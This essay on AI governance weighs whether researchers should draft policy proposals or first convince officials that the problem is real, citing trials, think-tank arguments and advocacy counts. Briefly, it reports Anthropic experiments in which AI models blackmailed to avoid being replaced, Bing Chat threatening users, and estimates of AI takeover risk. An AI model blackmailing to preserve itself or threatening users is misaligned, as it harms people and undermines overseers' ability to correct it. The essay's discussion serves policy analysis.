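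Nobody assigned old and new messages at random, so the gap could reflect some other difference between the departments. But it persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a letter has the staff and routine to do so and only has to change the wording, while one that sent a letter just for an experiment has to decide to start again, which most didn't do.

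Forgetting doesn't seem to explain it either. Of 15 city contacts who said they remembered the results years later, 14 had them right. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, a key answer was for their leaders to make it a priority, while stronger evidence was among the least popular answers.

### How much of this applies to AI

None of these studies compared a paper that describes a problem with the same paper plus a proposal. The policies they studied were also much easier to adopt than most of what AI governance researchers suggest. Reminder letters are cheap, few people oppose them, and a mayor can order them. An AI licensing law would have well-funded opponents, and even if a staffer loved the idea, committees and both chambers of Congress would still have to agree. Orpheus left Washington struck by how few bills pass and at how many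 steps a bill can fail. If cities adopted barely a quarter of the messages they had designed and tested themselves, a legislature will probably adopt a much smaller share of the AI proposals it receives.

The mayors also heard about a policy that other governments had already tried, with measured results. AI governance researchers can rarely offer such evidence. Nobody has run a randomised trial of a licence for frontier models, and the disasters it is supposed to prevent are too rare for a count of them to show whether it works. Researchers can borrow evidence from aviation or medicine, test parts of a proposal on a small scale, or work through how a company might evade it, but they will usually be asking officials to act on an argument rather than on measured results.

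That may be less of a handicap than it sounds, since the strength of the evidence barely predicted what American cities adopted. But if officials are about as likely to take up a measure that failed its trial as one that passed, they are unlikely to screen out a bad AI proposal that nobody has tested. The researcher who drafts it has to do more of the screening beforehand.

The finding about existing routines seems most likely to carry over, because it concerns how organisations behave more than what the policy is about. DellaVigna and colleagues note a similar result in an earlier study, where innovations funded by the US aid agency were taken up more widely if they used established distribution channels. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had more influence on municipalities that already sent reminders, though they caution that another explanation is possible.

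Several cases in AI policy fit this pattern. When CSET recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, the United States already had officials who licensed exports of sensitive technology. The IAPS fellow who commented on a Senate bill and a NIST guidance document proposed changes to texts that others were already writing. CAIP's model bill, by contrast, needed a regulatory office that didn't exist. A few cases prove little, and some AI risks may need a new institution even if policymakers are less likely to adopt a proposal for one. But a researcher with two equally good designs has a reason to prefer the one that an existing office could carry out.

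Cities adopted 33% of messages when the employee who had worked on the trial was still in the job, and 19% when that person had left. The sample is small, so the difference is suggestive at best, but it supports finding out who is likely to stay in an office and sending the proposal to more than one person there.

AI policy groups could test whether policymakers make more use of research that comes with a proposal. They already hold hundreds of briefings, and could choose at random which offices get a paper on a problem and which get the same paper with a draft bill attached. They would then count how many offices acted on what they received over the following year, for example by asking for another meeting, proposing an amendment or sponsoring a bill. If 10% of offices acted on the plain paper and 20% on the one with a bill, the experiment would need about 200 offices in each half to have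 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Congress has enough offices, with 535 voting members, but staffers talk to each other and some would read both versions.

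## When is defining the problem the more useful work?

American cities left most of their own tested messages unused, and some AI proposals have also gone unused. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. Experts have long recommended this screening, and it costs relatively little. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but by July 2026 it was still not compulsory. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, uses this case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) to argue that the field already has enough good measures. Segerie argues that governments don't adopt them because few senior policymakers believe the risks are serious.

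### Belief before recommendations

Segerie describes four levels that a policymaker can reach. At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3 they keep pushing even when it hurts them or they are alone. He thinks the outcome depends on the levels of the 100 to 1,000 most influential people, including advisers and journalists as well as ministers.

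By his own rough estimate, at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0. The US Congress is further along. He reports that 40 current members have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people), up from "a handful" in early 2023, though he counts only about three at Level 3. He also writes that the number who have publicly discussed these topics doubles roughly every 5.5 months. That rate can't have held for the whole period, since even two members would have become about 300.

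To see what organisations tell governments, Segerie's team also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That is nearly all of them if the total was about 1,600, as stated at the opening session (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). The word "cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that people can describe a takeover without using the word, and had an AI model check every submission. In that check, about 7% raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added this correction to his post, but maintained that under 1% explicitly discussed extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

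Even the corrected figure reflects what organisations chose to write, which may differ from what they or the officials reading them believe. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. The groups named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign it. Segerie thinks such caution is common and keeps officials from hearing the concern.

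Segerie also warns that a recommendation is "brittle" if officials adopt it without understanding the reason for it. Suppose a company asks for an exemption from incident reporting because the paperwork is slow. An official who doesn't know what the reports are for will struggle to judge whether the exemption matters or to defend the rule. But in a first meeting, Segerie would sometimes accept a useful measure that doesn't require the policymaker to understand catastrophic risk.

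Some research directly helps convince policymakers that there is a problem. Segerie shows them Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models in a simulated company sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Although the experiments come with no policy recommendation, he considers them the best demonstration that advanced models could be dangerous. He also wants more research on which explanations persuade officials, since CeSIA had to work this out by trial and error.

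Segerie tells readers to discount his view because his think tank does the kind of work he wants more of. Much of his evidence also comes from his own meetings, and policymakers who have never discussed extinction with him may have discussed it with others.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to worry about raising alarm without proposing solutions. His essay *On Pessimization* describes how people can bring about the opposite of what they want. He argues that early AI safety advocates convinced many people that very powerful AI was coming but gave them little to do about it, and that much of the resulting energy went into founding companies that now race to build it. It is hard to know how many of these companies would have existed anyway. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary mistakes explain most of what Ngo says about activist movements.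 That may be true, but such mistakes can still lead to an arms race.

Segerie partly agrees with Ngo. He thinks the main danger is raising awareness without making specific requests, and replies that many requests are now ready, such as supporting enforcement of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But that request is possible only because other people had already drafted the code. ControlAI's British campaign won lawmakers' support without a drafted policy, but someone would still have to write one before Parliament could pass it.

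Waiting for a disaster to convince everyone is risky too. Segerie cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who argues that an event changes minds only if people already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, can quickly recognise it, and can see an obvious next step. In Kingdon's terms, somebody has to prepare the problem as well as the policy before a window opens. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, Segerie found that officials worried more about cyberattacks but rarely went on to consider loss of control, and some asked him whether it was just hype. The Hugging Face hack later that summer had a more concrete result, partly because there was already a law to amend. Within weeks, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

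### More ideas than people to promote them

Some proposals go unused because nobody takes them to a policymaker. Green-Lowe (2025), in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He used the websites of organisations he knew, and some information from LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government-relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did, and left out government employees, technical AI safety researchers and most professors.

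The estimate depends on many quick judgements, and he did not publish the list, though he offered to show it to people with specific questions. He also left out his own group, CAIP. Counting its ten staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers would raise it again, to 3.4. Many researchers also brief officials, but the ratio was still almost three to one when he assumed that they all spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective as advocates. The imbalance is probably real, then, at least for the United States in 2025.

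Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates should be reversed, because research affects policy mainly by making advocates more effective. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A crew of 1,000 can build more houses if one person surveys the land full-time, but in a crew of two, both should be putting up walls. By the same reasoning, another paper adds little when there are fewer than 60 advocates to use it.

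He lists eleven "orphaned" policies that, as far as he knew, nobody had adequately developed and promoted. In 2020 GovAI proposed that AI companies promise to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. The proposal included profit brackets, but nobody had written a clause that a company could add to its charter. Another idea, from 2021, was for the US government to promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards. Nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

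These examples support the advice to bring proposals as much as they count against it, because they lack the detail that makes a proposal usable. Green-Lowe wants researchers to stop adding general ideas and to draft or promote existing ones. He also found that many policymakers needed basic explanations. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI developers. An advocate can explain that in an informal conversation, without new research.

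He also has a stake in this argument, because CAIP was short of money and the series opens with a post that was partly a fundraiser for it.

The backlog may not be enough, for two reasons. First, some of the ideas may be orphans because they are bad. One reader, who called the ratings "hot-takes", thought only four of the eleven were clearly good, and argued that a field should generate many more ideas than it drafts so that it can drop the worst. Second, even the good measures might not make AI safe. Segerie cites ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic had the highest score, 35%, and a company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would score 59%. So companies could improve a lot by copying each other but would still fall well short of SaferAI's standard.

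Segerie also relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies and governments make roughly the effort they make now, and 7% under a strong international agreement to slow down. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, but even the revised ones imply that political will could more than halve the risk. They also imply that nearly a one in five risk would remain under an agreement that no government has come close to signing. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but argues that an agreement would give researchers time to work on the problem.

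### Proposals that come too early

AI governance researchers once had a stronger case for defining problems before proposing solutions. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn (2017) wrote that progress was held up by poorly defined, entangled research questions and by a lack of institutions able to absorb new researchers. He called for more "disentanglement research", which the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* defines as work on ideas and questions in an area that has not yet settled its core concepts and methods.

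Whether governments should slow AI development is a question of this sort. The answer depends on whether rivals would catch up, whether safety researchers would use the extra time well, and whether a later, faster burst of progress would be more dangerous. Someone who drafts a bill without separating these questions could solve one problem and worsen another. Flynn thought that even slight progress on such questions could open up large areas of work for other researchers and for people who implement policies.

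An older career guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, likewise told newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It warned that they could easily make things worse by accident, citing the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each consider publicising a risky idea, and nine think it would do harm but one disagrees, the idea still gets out, so the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone.

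Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". Since 2017, governments have passed AI laws, and researchers can now study the systems they want to regulate. But some questions are still at the stage he described. Segerie is impatient with further study of familiar risks but makes an exception for the question of whether AI systems can have feelings. AI that automates AI research, the subject of CSET's closed workshop, may also be at that stage.

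According to Segerie, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the AI Action Plan, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks that early policy choices made in haste can lock in bad rules that are hard to correct. Ball also considers the US government incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. California's compute threshold shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. If a rule creates an agency or a consulting industry, the people who work there have a reason to keep it.

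Segerie thinks the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. He argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than lock-in. This doesn't quite follow. As well as making a good rule more valuable, a high risk makes a bad rule more harmful if it increases the risk or uses up the political attention that a better one needed. Someone who expects disaster still has to ask whether a particular proposal would help.

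Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) offer a more useful reply to Ball in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They are responding to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments adopt major regulation. Governor Newsom, for example, said that California's approach must be based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor of SB 53. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that waiting for it before regulating can prevent it from emerging.

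Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so outside researchers could not learn from the mistake. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

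Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 such goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more to meet them. A duty to report incidents is one such rule. It restricts what companies may build much less than a ban or a licence would, and the reports can show whether stricter rules are needed.

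Such rules can still be based on a mistaken view of the problem, as SB 53's narrow definition of an incident was. A state that relied only on the required reports would not have learned of the Hugging Face hack. But correcting a definition is easier than abolishing an agency, so the risk of lock-in is a better argument for starting with rules like these than for having none.

### Research that influences policy slowly

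Carol Weiss, who surveyed officials about mental health research in the 1970s, doubted that research usually affects policy by settling a particular decision. In *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977), she described an "enlightenment function", in which ideas from many studies gradually reach officials through colleagues, journalists and conferences, and change what they see as a problem and which responses they consider. An official may be influenced this way without being able to name a single study. A paper without a proposal can therefore still affect policy, perhaps more than one whose proposal everyone rejected.

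In a 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss also warned that this process doesn't filter out poor or outdated research, and that it simplifies and distorts ideas. Officials can end up misled, which she called "endarkenment". Critics can at least check a specific proposal before anyone acts on it.

Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, made a related argument in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). He contrasted valuing research for its products, such as papers and policy ideas, with valuing it for building a field of experts. People who study a subject gain knowledge, credibility and contacts, and can then advise on decisions that nobody foresaw when they started. CSET's former director took his knowledge of chip controls to the White House in much this way. On Dafoe's account, a paper may be worth writing for what its author learns, even if no official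 reads it.

This is plausible, but it could excuse almost any paper, because we can't yet tell a paper that will have influence later from one that never will. 80,000 Hours' warning that much AI governance research may prove useless applies to both. Dafoe also doesn't show that describing problems builds more expertise than designing policies. CAIP's staff, for example, learned what NIST wanted only because they were drafting a bill.

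Problem-defining research can also help officials immediately. CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025) examines five American proposals for governing advanced AI and identifies the assumptions each depends on, without telling policymakers which to adopt. A licence for models above a compute threshold, for example, depends on the assumption that more computing means more danger. Officials who know this can decide whether they believe it and watch for signs that it is no longer true. This kind of analysis is most useful to officials who have several competing proposals and no easy way to compare them.

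### When each argument holds

Segerie's argument holds when a workable measure exists and the people who could adopt it doubt that the danger is real. An official who accepts the danger may still do nothing because no one has made the measure a priority, and more evidence of risk won't help much then. Officials' questions are a rough guide to which work is more useful. An official who asks whether the danger could actually happen needs the problem defined, and one who asks which department would run the measure needs a proposal.

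Green-Lowe's case for advocacy is strongest where someone has already drafted a sound policy but nobody is presenting it to policymakers. It is weaker for risks with no good policy to promote, and for researchers who would make poor advocates.

Flynn's advice to untangle the questions first still applies when a plausible answer to one of them would reverse a recommendation. If the answer would only change a number, such as a reporting deadline, a researcher can draft the recommendation now and leave the number open to revision. Ball's worry about lock-in matters more for policies that are harder to undo, so it is a stronger objection to a permanent international agency than to a reporting rule that legislators review every year.

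The influence that Weiss described is slow. If governments make the most important decisions about AI within a few years, many of the ideas now spreading through articles and conferences will reach officials too late. Dafoe's experts could still help if officials know who they are and call them.
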